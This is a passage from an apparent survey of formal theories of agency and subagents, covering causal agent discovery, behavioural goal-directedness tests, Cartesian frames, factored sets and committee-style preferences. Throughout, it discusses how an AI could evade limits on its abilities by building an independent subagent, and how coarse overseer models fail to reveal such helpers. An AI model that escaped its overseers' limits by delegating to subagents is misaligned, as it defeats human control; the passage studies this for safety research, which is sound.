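Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on dividing the variables into mechanisms and ordinary variables. He replied that in a repeated game the ordinary variables alone yield a natural division, as an appendix to the paper shows. Mechanisms are whatever persists from round to round, and ordinary variables are what happens within a round. For example, a gambler twice chooses an arm of a slot machine, X, and receives a payout, U. The gambler's rule in the second round depends on what happened in the first. If one removes the first round's choice and payout from the graph, the machine's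 first-round payout mechanism points directly to the gambler's second-round rule. Merging the mechanisms of the two rounds leaves an arrow from the payout mechanism, Ũ, to the gambler's rule, X̃, so the algorithm identifies the gambler as an agent.

That answer works well for gamblers and for systems in training, but less well for created subagents, because A may build B only once and B may act only once. Someone would have to imagine A building B repeatedly under altered conditions, and decide which conditions to alter. Another commenter on the post *Discovering Agents* pointed out that agents capable of reflection can change their policy after a single event. In such agents, what happens within a round directly affects the mechanisms, so the two can no longer be separated.

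Everitt said that reflexes and ants both inherit their agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. He also answered the complaint that nobody could carry out the experiments. He wrote that an algorithm that lists all the agents in one's surroundings is "not possible, at least not yet", and that the value lies in having an experiment that someone could run in principle. This is a fair defence of the concept, but an overseer who has to decide whether A has just built an agent needs a test that can be run in practice.

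The graph's level of detail also matters. Replying to a question, Zachary Kenton said he expected that merging variables would not change whether the method finds agency, but could change how many agents it finds. The paper's example is a learning system in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts the reward for each. A detailed graph of this system has two agents, because the actor aims for high ratings from the critic and the critic aims for ratings that match the actual reward. A coarser graph of the same system has one agent. The modeller's choice of detail can therefore decide whether A counts as having created a second agent or merely extended itself.

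*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) takes a step towards limiting this freedom by giving a condition under which a group described as one unit is not an agent in any non-trivial sense. The condition requires that no mechanism within the group responds to any other mechanism, and that the higher-level description loses no information about the group's inputs. When it holds, describing robots with fixed programs as a fleet does not make the fleet an agent. Adding A to the group breaks the condition, since A's choice of program responds to how the world works. The paper presents the result as a first example, with a more complete theory still to come.

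### Judging by behaviour

Other tests avoid the question of mechanisms by looking only at what a system does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of an observed path. One treats the system as a device that reacts to its inputs by fixed rules, and the other treats it as an agent that pursues a goal more or less competently. If both start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

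P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D),

where G and D are the probabilities that the agent explanation and the device explanation assign to the behaviour.

One test used a marker moving through a grid of walls and coloured balloons. When the marker ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by roughly 940 to one. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

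Orseau and colleagues classify frozen policies differently. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, contains a trained network that plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a very long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. The network is therefore better described as an agent, although it could not adapt if the rules changed. This classification seems more useful for finding created subagents, because it counts a competent frozen B as an agent and the boulder, whose path is easier to predict with physics, as a device.

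Kenton and colleagues raise two problems with this test. If a system has very few possible actions, there is almost nothing for a goal to explain, and a test that considers only actual behaviour may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. The result also depends on the observer's starting assumptions, as Orseau and colleagues acknowledge by calling the probability subjective.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score for how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming that it acts at random. In the paper's version of the mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can tell which side has the cheese. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and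 one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The system does not have to adapt or be retrained, so a fixed robot can score as high as one that learns.

The score depends heavily on which goal one measures. A mouse that always goes left scores the full 0.69 for pursuing leftward movement but zero for pursuing the cheese, which it finds only half the time. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, and they recommend measuring goals over other variables. The robot that only goes east would have a perfect score for going east, and so would a boulder if the modeller treated its direction as a choice. A dangerous B may score low if the overseer doesn't think to measure its actual goal. Computing the score also requires running alternative policies in B's environment, which an overseer may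 be unable to do once B has left.

### Agency relative to a frame

These tests may disagree because there is no single fact for them to find. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency is relative to a "reference frame", a set of commitments the observer makes beforehand. The paper starts from four conditions for agency: a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate in the system, a goal, and adaptation in pursuit of that goal. Each depends on a choice by the observer. A person holding a stick can be treated as one system or two. Whether an action originates in the system depends on the causal variables in the model, a point for which the paper cites *Discovering Agents*. Any behaviour fits some goal, so the observer also needs a principle for excluding meaningless ones, such as attributing to a rock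 the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

Whether the created robot is adaptive depends on how adaptation is defined. The robot listens for the right door, and its policy gives a different action for each situation. That policy is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts, because it always responds to the same situation in the same way.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames to later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary. That claim is stronger than their examples require, since they also suggest choosing frames by how well the frames predict or explain. Velocity is also relative to a frame, and engineers still build speed limiters by agreeing on one. People could agree on a frame for agency too, but A could still look for gaps in it.

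*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. *A Matter of Time* (2026) sets a more demanding standard, based on how living things maintain themselves. It argues that a target assigned by a designer is not enough for goal-directedness, and that agents must adjust how they interact with the world in light of what has not yet happened. By that standard, even a B that learns and plans might not be an agent if its only goal is the one A gave it. A rule against creating agents that used this standard would exempt the subagents A has most reason to build.

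## Subagents as agents with fewer options: Cartesian frames

The causal tests are meant to show whether a system is an agent. With *Cartesian frames*, the user decides beforehand which part of the world is the agent and what it can choose, and the mathematics then relates one agent's options to another's. Scott Garrabrant developed the frames in a series of posts in 2020. The earlier examples of a football player and of a person who rules out one of her own actions come from those posts. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of the theory to philosophers.

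### Options, environments and worlds

A frame C = (X, E, ·) consists of a set X of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a rule · that gives a world p·e for every option p and environment e. W is the set of all worlds under consideration. (Garrabrant writes A for X.) One can draw a small frame as a table with a row for each option and a column for each environment, like the payoff table of a game but with worlds in place of payoffs. The table doesn't show what the agent wants or will choose.

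Garrabrant's own examples are mostly about people, so the following one, with robots A and B, extends his theory to a case he does not discuss. A picks a digit x, B picks a digit y, and nature picks a digit z, each of them 0 or 1. The three digits together name the world, so 010 is the world where A picked 0, B picked 1 and nature picked 0. If the two robots count as a single agent, "the pair", that agent has four options and faces two environments:

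| The pair's option (x, y) | z = 0 | z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010 | 011 |
| 1, 0 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110 | 111 |

If A alone is the agent, B's choice becomes part of the environment:

| A's option x | y = 0, z = 0 | y = 0, z = 1 | y = 1, z = 0 | y = 1, z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 |
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |

Both tables contain the same eight worlds. They differ only in where the line between agent and environment runs, which explains the word "Cartesian".

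Garrabrant treats two frames as equivalent if they differ only in repeated rows or columns. If A had two buttons that both picked 0, its table would have an extra row identical to the first, but A could do nothing new.

### Ensuring

A statement about the world corresponds to the set S of worlds in which it is true. An agent can *ensure* S if it has an option that leads to a world in S whatever the environment does:

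S is in Ensure(C) if there is an option p in X such that p·e is in S for every e in E.

In a table, this means that some row lies entirely within S.

The statement x = y is true in the worlds 000, 001, 110 and 111. The pair can ensure it by choosing (0, 0), because that row contains only 000 and 001. A alone cannot ensure it, because its first row includes 010 and its second includes 100. B alone cannot either if it has to pick without seeing x. Together, the robots therefore have a power that neither has alone. The same idea appears in the study of impact penalties as the pair's excess power.

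Garrabrant says that an agent *controls* S if it can both ensure S and prevent it. A controls whether x is 0, and neither robot controls z.

To compare two frames over the same worlds, Garrabrant uses *morphisms*. Let C = (X, E, ·) and D = (Y, F, ⋆). A morphism from C to D consists of a function g from X to Y and a function h from F to E, such that

g(p) ⋆ f = p · h(f) for every option p in X and every environment f in F.

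The function g translates C's options into options of D, and h translates D's environments into environments of C. The equation requires that an option of C, combined with a translated environment, give the same world as the translated option combined with the original environment. One morphism from A to the pair fixes B's choice at 0. Then g turns A's choice x into the pair's choice (x, 0), and h turns nature's z into the environment in which B picks 0 and nature picks z, so both combinations give the world x0z.

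Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, proved that if there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D, then Ensure(C) ⊆ Ensure(D). Suppose an option p keeps the world in S in all of C's environments. If D's agent chooses g(p), then in any environment f of D the result is g(p) ⋆ f = p · h(f), which is in S. Garrabrant therefore reads a morphism from C to D as a sign that "D is at least as strong as C".

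### The definition of a subagent

The morphism from A to the pair described only the case in which B picks 0. Garrabrant calls C a subagent of D, written C ◁ D, when there are enough morphisms to account for every environment C might face. In his posts, he states the definition in three ways and proves them equivalent.

Under the *covering* definition, which is the easiest to check, C ◁ D if, for every environment e of C, there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and an environment f of D with h(f) = e. Whatever environment C's agent is in, one can redescribe its choice as a choice by D's agent. For A and the pair, two morphisms are enough, one for each digit that B might pick, because together they reach all four columns of A's table.

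The *currying* definition is named after the technique of splitting a function of two arguments into two steps. Under this definition, C ◁ D if there is a frame K, whose "worlds" are the options of D, such that C is equivalent to playing K first and then combining the result with D's environment. C's agent thus plays a game that decides what D's agent does. In the robots' game, A picks x and B picks y, which gives the pair's option (x, y), and this is then combined with nature's z. For a footballer, K is what happens within the team, and D is the team against its opponents.

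The *categorical* definition, the shortest, uses a frame ⊥ whose options are the worlds and whose single environment changes nothing. Each environment e of C corresponds to one morphism from C to ⊥, which sends every option p to the world p·e. C ◁ D if each of these morphisms equals some morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. This means that C's agent affects the world only through D's agent. Once B's and nature's digits are fixed, A's digit determines the pair's option, which determines the world.

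The subagent relation is transitive. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a corporation whose sales department employs a personal assistant. The assistant may be a subagent of the sales department, and therefore of the corporation, without being a subagent of the finance department.

Two different agents can also be subagents of each other. In another of Garrabrant's examples, Alice can choose cake, choose pie, or leave the choice to Bob. Alice and Bob as a team can get cake or pie, and Alice is a subagent of the team. If Alice commits never to leave the choice to Bob, she has the same two options as the team. The team is therefore equivalent to this committed Alice, so the team is also a subagent of the original Alice. Garrabrant compares Alice's third option to a mixed strategy in game theory, with Bob in place of a coin flip.

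### Commitments and team members

Garrabrant deliberately uses "subagent" for both commitments and team membership. He argues that they are fundamentally the same concept, partly because the definition is simple. He also defines each separately.

C is an *additive* subagent of D if the two face the same environments and C has only some of D's options, so that adding the missing rows to C's table gives D's table. Formally, there are sets X, Y and Z, with X ⊆ Y, and a function from Y × Z to W, such that C is equivalent to the frame with options X and environments Z, and D is equivalent to the frame with options Y and environments Z.

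Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a driver. The numbers show how much she likes each outcome:

| Road | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A driver who commits never to take the country road is an additive subagent of the driver who can take all three roads. The committed driver can guarantee only a 5, by taking the highway, while the other can guarantee a 6.

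C is a *multiplicative* subagent of D if C is one member of the team D and the other members count as part of C's environment. In symbols, there are sets X, Y and Z and a function from X × Y × Z to W, where D chooses from X × Y with Z as its environment, and C chooses from X with Y × Z as its environment. The robots fit this form exactly, with A's digit in X, B's in Y and nature's in Z.

In the currying form, the two kinds differ in the inner game K. For an additive subagent, K has only one environment, so nobody else affects what D does. For a multiplicative subagent, every option of D is a possible result of K.

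Therefore, if B can pick either digit, A is a multiplicative subagent of the pair. If B instead runs a fixed program that copies A's digit, A's two choices lead to (0, 0) and (1, 1), two of the four rows in the pair's table. A together with the program is then an additive subagent of the pair. The same is true for any other program that makes y a fixed function of x.

Many subagents are neither purely additive nor purely multiplicative. Suppose B's program forbids it to pick 1 unless A does, but otherwise leaves it free. This rules out (0, 1) for the pair, so A is one member of a team with the three remaining options. Every subagent relation has this structure, according to Garrabrant and colleagues' *decomposition theorem*. C ◁ D exactly when some intermediate agent is an additive subagent of D and has C as a multiplicative subagent. Garrabrant illustrates this with a group of children who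 choose between baseball and football. Once they choose football, the group has fewer options, and Alice the footballer is a member of this restricted group.

The theorem shows that the general relation covers only commitments, teams and their combinations. It does not show that commitment and membership are one concept, since two distinct relationships can also occur one after the other. Commitment and membership also differ in which worlds they leave possible. With a free B, all eight worlds remain possible, but with a copying B, only the four in which x = y do.

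The following table shows what each agent can ensure. When B sees A's digit, it can choose among four programs: always pick 0, always pick 1, copy A, or pick the opposite. Garrabrant and colleagues' general method for splitting a team into two members gives B the same four options.

| Agent | Relation to the pair | x = 0 | y = 0 | x = y | x ≠ y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pair | the pair itself | yes | yes | yes | yes |
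| A, with a free B | multiplicative | yes | no | no | no |
| A, with a copying B | additive | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A, with a B that may pick 1 only if A does | both in turn | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A free B that cannot see x | multiplicative | no | yes | no | no |
| A free B that sees x | multiplicative | no | yes | yes | yes |

The pair can ensure anything that any of the subagents can. The B that sees x can still ensure either x = y or x ≠ y, whichever it chooses, because it moves second. A with a free B can't ensure either outcome, and neither can a B that cannot see x.

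The table also shows why teams and choices between commitments differ in what they can ensure. The pair can be treated as an agent that first chooses between always matching and always differing. Whatever the pair can ensure, it can also ensure after one of these two commitments. Garrabrant proves the general result that, apart from degenerate cases, an agent that may choose which of two games to play can ensure exactly what at least one of the two players could. A team, however, can ensure things that none of its members can, such as x = y for two robots that choose without seeing each other's choices.

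Garrabrant at first claimed that the rule for choices also applied to control, but deleted the claim after a reader, Ramana Kumar, found a counterexample. A lamp can illustrate it. One agent can guarantee only that the lamp is on, and another only that it is off. Neither controls the lamp, but an agent that can choose which of the two to be does control it.

### Robots that build robots

The main difficulty in applying this theory to limits on AI systems is that a subagent never has more power than its superagent. If C ◁ D and C has at least one possible environment, there is a morphism from C to D, so D can ensure everything that C can. But the subagents that agents create in Armstrong's work can do more than their makers.

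A small change to the robots' game shows the mismatch. Suppose the designers don't want any robot to pick 1, so they impose a limit that forbids A to pick it. A now has a single option, x = 0, and its table has one row. B can still pick either digit. B is not a subagent of A, because B can ensure y = 1 and A cannot. Instead, A is a subagent of B, the robot it built, because A has nothing left to decide and the pair's options are therefore the same as B's.

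The definition also doesn't depend on how B came to exist. B is a multiplicative subagent of the pair whether A built it, hired it or has never heard of it. Any two robots form such a pair, and every agent, however independent, is a subagent of ⊥, an imaginary agent that picks the world directly. We therefore can't infer who is responsible for B from the fact that it is a subagent of some larger agent. A rule that forbade A to have subagents in this sense would also make little sense, since A already has them, just as a person creates one by ruling out an option in her head.

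The boulder question also remains open. Frames assume free choice, so one must decide whether B has options before drawing its table. If B's program is fixed, B has one row. If that program is the copying one, B ensures x = y whatever A and nature do, but it can't prevent x = y and so controls nothing. If one imagines that B could have run any of the four programs, it has four rows and a good deal of control. The theory gives no reason to prefer one table to the other, and one could draw a table for a boulder too. Rohin Shah's summary of the theory in the Alignment Newsletter used the atmosphere as an example of an "agent" that chooses whether to trap sunlight. He said that it should not be modelled as an agent, and picked it so that readers would attend to the rule itself.

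Frames do describe precisely what A gives up when it makes B independent. A can ensure that y is 0 if B copies A, but not if B is free to choose, even if B wants exactly what A wants and will pick 0 anyway. This loss of control lets A evade a limit on its abilities.

### Adding time

Cartesian frames have no built-in order of events. An option can be a single move or a plan for a whole year, and a world can be a single state or a complete history. Garrabrant shows how to add time. For each moment, he groups all histories that agree up to that moment, and then moves whatever the agent has settled by then into the environment. This leaves an agent with only the later decisions to make.

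His example also has three digits. Yosef picks the first, Zoe the second, and Yosef the third. At the start, Yosef has eight options, because for either first digit he can follow one of four rules for the third: 0, 1, the same as Zoe's, or the opposite. Once his first digit is treated as part of the environment, he has sixteen, because his rule for the third digit can now depend on both earlier digits. The later Yosef is still weaker, since he can no longer choose the first digit, so the number of rows in a table doesn't reliably measure an agent's power.

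In exchange, Yosef can now *observe* Zoe's digit. Garrabrant says that an agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that behaves like the first when the fact is true and like the second when it is false. Yosef doesn't meet this condition at the start, because his first digit can't depend on what Zoe does next, but the later Yosef does. Garrabrant proves that, in general, each later agent is a multiplicative subagent of the earlier one, and that it can observe everything the earlier agent could but can't ensure anything the earlier agent couldn't.

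Suppose A first writes B's program and then picks x. At the start, A can ensure everything the pair can, because it can choose any combination of program and digit. Writing the program and starting B can only reduce what A can still ensure, since building B was already one of A's options. If someone limited A by checking at each moment what it can still ensure, delegation would look like a loss of power, even if B then did what the limit was supposed to prevent.

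With time added, the tables can also show one way B depends on A. In another of Garrabrant's examples, a person decides whether to carry an umbrella, but a meteor may destroy the Earth before that person is born. The table then has a column for the meteor, where every choice leads to the same world. The person cannot ensure having an umbrella, but can ensure having one if there is no meteor. B's table would similarly have a column for the case in which A never builds B. B's options make no difference in that column, and A controls at an earlier moment whether the world falls in it.

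This comes closer to "A built B" but still covers too much. Anyone who could have ensured that B was built, and could also have prevented it, stands in the same relation to B. A manager who could order or forbid the construction would count, even without writing any of B's program. Conversely, if another robot would have built B in A's place, A does not control B's existence, even if A does all the building. Frames describe what an agent could have brought about, so identifying who actually made B requires a separate account of causes.

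We can also describe A in more than one way after it has written the program. The later A is an additive subagent of the earlier one if we treat the program as a commitment that removes the pair's other options, and a multiplicative subagent if we treat it as a past choice that now belongs to the environment. Garrabrant prefers the second description as an account of time, in which possible worlds do not disappear as time passes and the agent only becomes better able to tell them apart.

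### Criticisms and open problems

Shah liked the theory as a way to make the boundary around an agent precise, but warned readers not to expect a method for finding the agents in a neural network. He judges foundational work partly by whether he can explain its main results without heavy notation. He could do this for most of the theory, but he found the general definition of a subagent too unintuitive to include in his summary, so he explained the additive and multiplicative kinds instead. These two are also more useful for applying the theory, because they make clear whether B has a choice of its own.

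A commenter pointed out that category theory, the branch of mathematics from which Garrabrant takes his morphisms, already has a standard notion of a subobject, which is stricter than ◁. It requires that g never send two options to the same one and that h reach every environment of C. A with a copying B meets both conditions as a subobject of the pair. A with a free B fails the second, because the pair has two environments and A has four, so h cannot reach them all. The standard notion covers commitments but excludes members of teams, which Garrabrant wanted to include.

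How one describes the world also affects what the frames reveal. Garrabrant and colleagues allow a coarse description that merges several worlds into one. Suppose an overseer records only whether the robots' digits contain an even or an odd number of 1s. A's table then shrinks to two rows and two columns:

| A's option x | B picks 0 | B picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | odd |
| 1 | odd | even |

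If A had also built a third robot that picks a digit of its own, A's table at this level would be the same once repeated columns were removed. Shah made a similar point about Alice and Bob, who can each press a button. Their separate tables don't show whether there is a Charlie who can press it too. An overseer with only a coarse table for A could not tell how many helpers A has. A table that recorded each robot's digit would show this, but the overseer would need to know about the robots to draw it.

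Ensuring is also all or nothing. If B picks 0 with probability 0.999, A can make x = y almost certain by picking 0, but it still doesn't ensure x = y. Real agents, including dangerous ones, can seldom guarantee an outcome, so a measure of power based on ensuring would count most of their abilities as zero. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding probabilities over environments as future work, and without them the theory can't describe an agent that maximises expected value. Garrabrant also named logical uncertainty, an agent's uncertainty about facts that it could in principle calculate, as a major open problem. The theory starts from a set of possible worlds, but an agent that hasn't finished a calculation may not know which worlds are possible.

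The 2021 paper raises two questions that bear on teams of AI systems: how far a larger agent's success depends on subagents whose values differ from its own, and which of those subagents it is most important to keep aligned. Frames can express how a team depends on its members. In the robots' game, for example, the pair loses its guarantee of x = y as soon as B decides for itself without seeing x. An account of the subagents' values would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from theories that treat an agent as a committee of preferences.

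### Factored sets

Garrabrant's next theory, *finite factored sets*, aims to model dependencies in a general way without treating belief or agency as a basic notion, whereas Cartesian frames start from an agent with options. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an interview about the theory, the host illustrates such dependencies with a game of chess. Your next move influences the outcome, and my guess about that influences my move, which then influences yours.

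A factored set describes each world by a list of independent coordinates, as the three digits do for the robots. A fact may depend on only some of the coordinates, and Garrabrant derives an order in time from these dependencies. A's digit depends on one coordinate, and whether x = y depends on that coordinate and on B's, so A's digit comes first. B's digit has its own coordinate if B is free, but depends on one of A's coordinates if B runs a program that A wrote. A factored set can therefore represent B's dependence on A, which frames without time cannot. Later work on *factored space models* develops this approach as an alternative to causal graphs for variables at several levels of detail.

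## Subagents as parts of a larger agent

Cartesian frames describe what the members of a team can do but not what they want. *Why Subagents?* starts from preferences. In its example, a committee choosing pizza toppings has no single ranking of them but still chooses consistently.

### Preferences by committee

Suppose the committee can have a pizza with plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, or both toppings. Since both members must agree to any change, the committee will add toppings to a cheese pizza but won't swap one topping for the other.

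John Wentworth distinguishes this from indifference. An indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as the swaps were free, while the committee keeps what it has. Economists call preferences with such gaps *incomplete*. The usual argument that rational agents maximise a utility function is that others can exploit agents that don't. For example, an agent that prefers pepperoni to mushroom, mushroom to cheese and cheese to pepperoni will pay for a series of swaps that leaves it with the pizza it started with. The committee can't return to its starting point this way, because every change it accepts benefits one member and harms neither.

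Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent preferences, meaning preferences without circles. Each member i gives every state s a utility uᵢ(s), and

the committee accepts a change from s to t exactly when uᵢ(t) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every member i.

The smallest number of members that can reproduce a given set of preferences is its *order dimension*. For the four pizzas it is two:

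| Pizza | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

One member would not be enough, because a single set of utilities would either rank one topping above the other or rate them equally, and a member who rated them equally would accept swaps in both directions. If olives become available and a third member cares only about olives, there are eight possible pizzas and the order dimension is three. With infinitely many states, the order dimension can be infinite.

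Gaps in preferences matter most when choices depend on history. In another of Wentworth's examples, a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but prefers Boston if she has come from Philadelphia. One can model her by splitting "New York" into two states, one for each route. She can never move directly from one of these states to the other, so she has no preference between them.

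Financial markets have a similar hidden state, the distribution of wealth among traders. Traders will not spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market "prefers" whatever distribution it has. Wentworth concluded that a market can be impossible to exploit without having a utility function. He suggested that human behaviour, which also depends heavily on history, approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximisers. He considered only preferences between outcomes that are certain and left the extension to uncertainty as an open problem.

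### Completing the preferences by contract

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that a committee with incomplete preferences can do better by its own standards if its members make contracts with each other. The idea came from Nate Soares, who is first author on *Corrigibility*. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* retells the dispute, which began in a public debate between Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

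In the new example, John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive random offers to replace their current pizza, and accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. Treating the vetoed pairs as ties doesn't work, because anchovy would have to be ranked equal to both mushroom and pepperoni, which are not ranked equal to each other.

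Under the contract, John gives up his veto on changes from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on changes from anchovy to pepperoni. A smaller version of the example shows the effect. Suppose they start with cheese and receive two offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy. They accept the first offer, whatever it is. The probabilities after the second are:

| | With the vetoes | With the contract |
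|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Pepperoni | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| Anchovy | 3/9 | 3/9 |
| John's expected utility | 19/9 | 20/9 |
| David's expected utility | 19/9 | 20/9 |

The contract moves probability from mushroom to pepperoni and leaves anchovy unchanged, so both men gain.

If the second offer were instead three times as likely to be pepperoni as anchovy, David would give up more anchovy than he gained. He and John could correct for this by drawing lots when they sign, so that John always gives up his veto but David gives up his with probability one third.

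The general argument concerns any three states X, Y and Z where the system prefers Y to X but has no preference between Z and either X or Y. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences *strongly incomplete*. The proof has three steps.

1. Add a preference for Z over X with probability p, and a preference for Y over Z with probability q. Raising p makes Z more frequent, and raising q makes it less frequent. Start with both at 1, then lower p if Z is now too frequent or q if it is too rare, until Z is as frequent as it was originally. The net effect is to move probability from X to Y, which every member prefers.
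2. If the preferences are not strongly incomplete, the gaps can be treated as ties. The states fall into groups with no preferences inside a group and the same preference between any two members of different groups. Ranking the groups gives a utility function.
3. A system with strongly incomplete preferences therefore has a reason to sign a contract, and it stops having one only when it has become a utility maximiser.

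The original committee from 2019 is not strongly incomplete. It lacks a preference only between pepperoni and mushroom, and utilities of 0, 1, 1 and 2, plus a slight reluctance to make pointless swaps, describe its preferences well enough. The contract argument requires a case like anchovy, where the agent has no preference between one option and either of two others, but does prefer one of those two to the other.

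### Replies from defenders of incomplete preferences

Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several of its assumptions. John and David must have the same beliefs about which offers will come, or they may not find a contract that both consider fair. Different beliefs would also let them make bets, which might repair the argument. They must also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell call this "inconsistently myopic", though it could describe a system whose designer or training set its preferences in advance. If John and David also planned ahead when trading, they would value a pizza partly for what they could later exchange it for. That value changes with time, so the contract would have to specify a policy.

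Bargaining can also fail. Contracts take resources to write and enforce, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a buyer and a seller with private information can't always complete a trade that would benefit both.

Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build agents that accept shutdown, a plan that the contract argument could undermine. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, he objected that it covers only one decision rule, which he called a "myopic veto rule". Under this rule, an agent rejects an offer if any of its utility functions ranks the offer below what the agent already has.

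Thornley agrees that this rule can lead to bad results. Suppose someone offers to swap the agent's mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, but won't swap mushroom for pepperoni directly. The myopic agent refuses the first swap and keeps mushroom, although it could have had pepperoni. An agent that planned both swaps together would accept them, without needing a preference between anchovy and either of the others.

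Another defender asked for an example in which the agent itself, rather than its imagined negotiating subagents, strictly prefers to make a commitment. This seems to be the main point of disagreement. Wentworth's earlier result lets us describe a system with incomplete preferences as a committee, but that doesn't mean the system contains negotiators. Members of a real committee or market can sign contracts and gain from them, whereas a person who can't compare two foods may have no subagent that loses when she takes either one.

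Even so, a single agent with John and David's shared preferences would have a reason to follow the contract, since doing so moves a ninth of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else. Thornley can accept this and still deny that the agent has acquired a preference about anchovy. The contract argument therefore shows that rigid vetoes are wasteful, but not that every agent must fill the gaps in its preferences.

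### Agents as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents an agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, with every probability above zero. This representation comes from *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts the outcomes it wants and acts to bring them about. It also suits language models, which assign probabilities to possible next words and are trained to assign a high log-probability to the actual text.

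Agent i, with distribution Pᵢ, values outcome o at log Pᵢ(o). Several agents combine by *logarithmic pooling*:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

The weights β₁ to βₙ are at least zero and sum to 1, and Z scales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. Pooling in this way is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the agents' values and converting it back into a distribution. An agent gains from joining if its expected value is higher under the pool than under its own distribution:

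Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o) > 0.

Lee and colleagues prove the following results about when every member can gain.

- **Two outcomes.** If two agents have different distributions over two outcomes, no positive weights make one of them strictly better off without making the other worse off.
- **Three or more outcomes.** For any number of agents n ≥ 2, and any weights that are all below 1, there are distributions for which every agent strictly gains.
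- **Linear pooling.** If the group instead takes the weighted average of its members' probabilities, it can never make one member strictly better off without making another worse off.
- **Incompatible agents.** For every n ≥ 2, there are non-uniform distributions P₁ to Pₙ such that at least one agent strictly loses whatever positive weights the group chooses.

With two outcomes, let xᵢ be the probability that agent i gives to the first, and x the pool's. The gain simplifies to

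Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)).

An agent that thinks the first outcome is more likely than not gains only if the pool's probability for that outcome is higher than its own. But x always lies between x₁ and x₂, so the pool's probability can't be higher than both agents'. For example, if the agents have equal weights and assign the first outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the pool's probability is about 0.79. The first agent gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.25.

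A third outcome allows both to gain. In the paper's construction for two agents, both strongly favour a shared outcome. Each also gives a small probability ε to an outcome of its own and a much smaller ε³ to the other agent's. With ε = 0.1 and equal weights, the probabilities are:

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 | 0.899 |
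| Agent 1's own | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |
| Agent 2's own | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |

Each agent's expected value is −0.333 alone, −0.204 in the logarithmic pool and −0.561 in the linear pool. Logarithmic pooling lets each agent nearly veto the other's private outcome, which leaves more probability for their shared outcome. Linear pooling is like choosing one agent at random to decide alone, so each often gets an outcome it considers almost impossible.

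These gains differ from the ones John and David get from their contract, where each needs the other to give something up. Agent 1 gains from the pool because the pool acts more decisively than Agent 1 does. Agent 1 could do even better alone by making the shared outcome certain, which would give it an expected value of log 0.899, or −0.106.

### Splitting an agent into parts

We can also start with a whole agent and look for its parts. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution P with no zero probabilities is a logarithmic pool of any chosen number of different agents, with any chosen weights as long as at least two are positive. With two equally weighted parts, one can have almost any distribution Q, and giving the other a distribution proportional to P²/Q makes the pool equal P.

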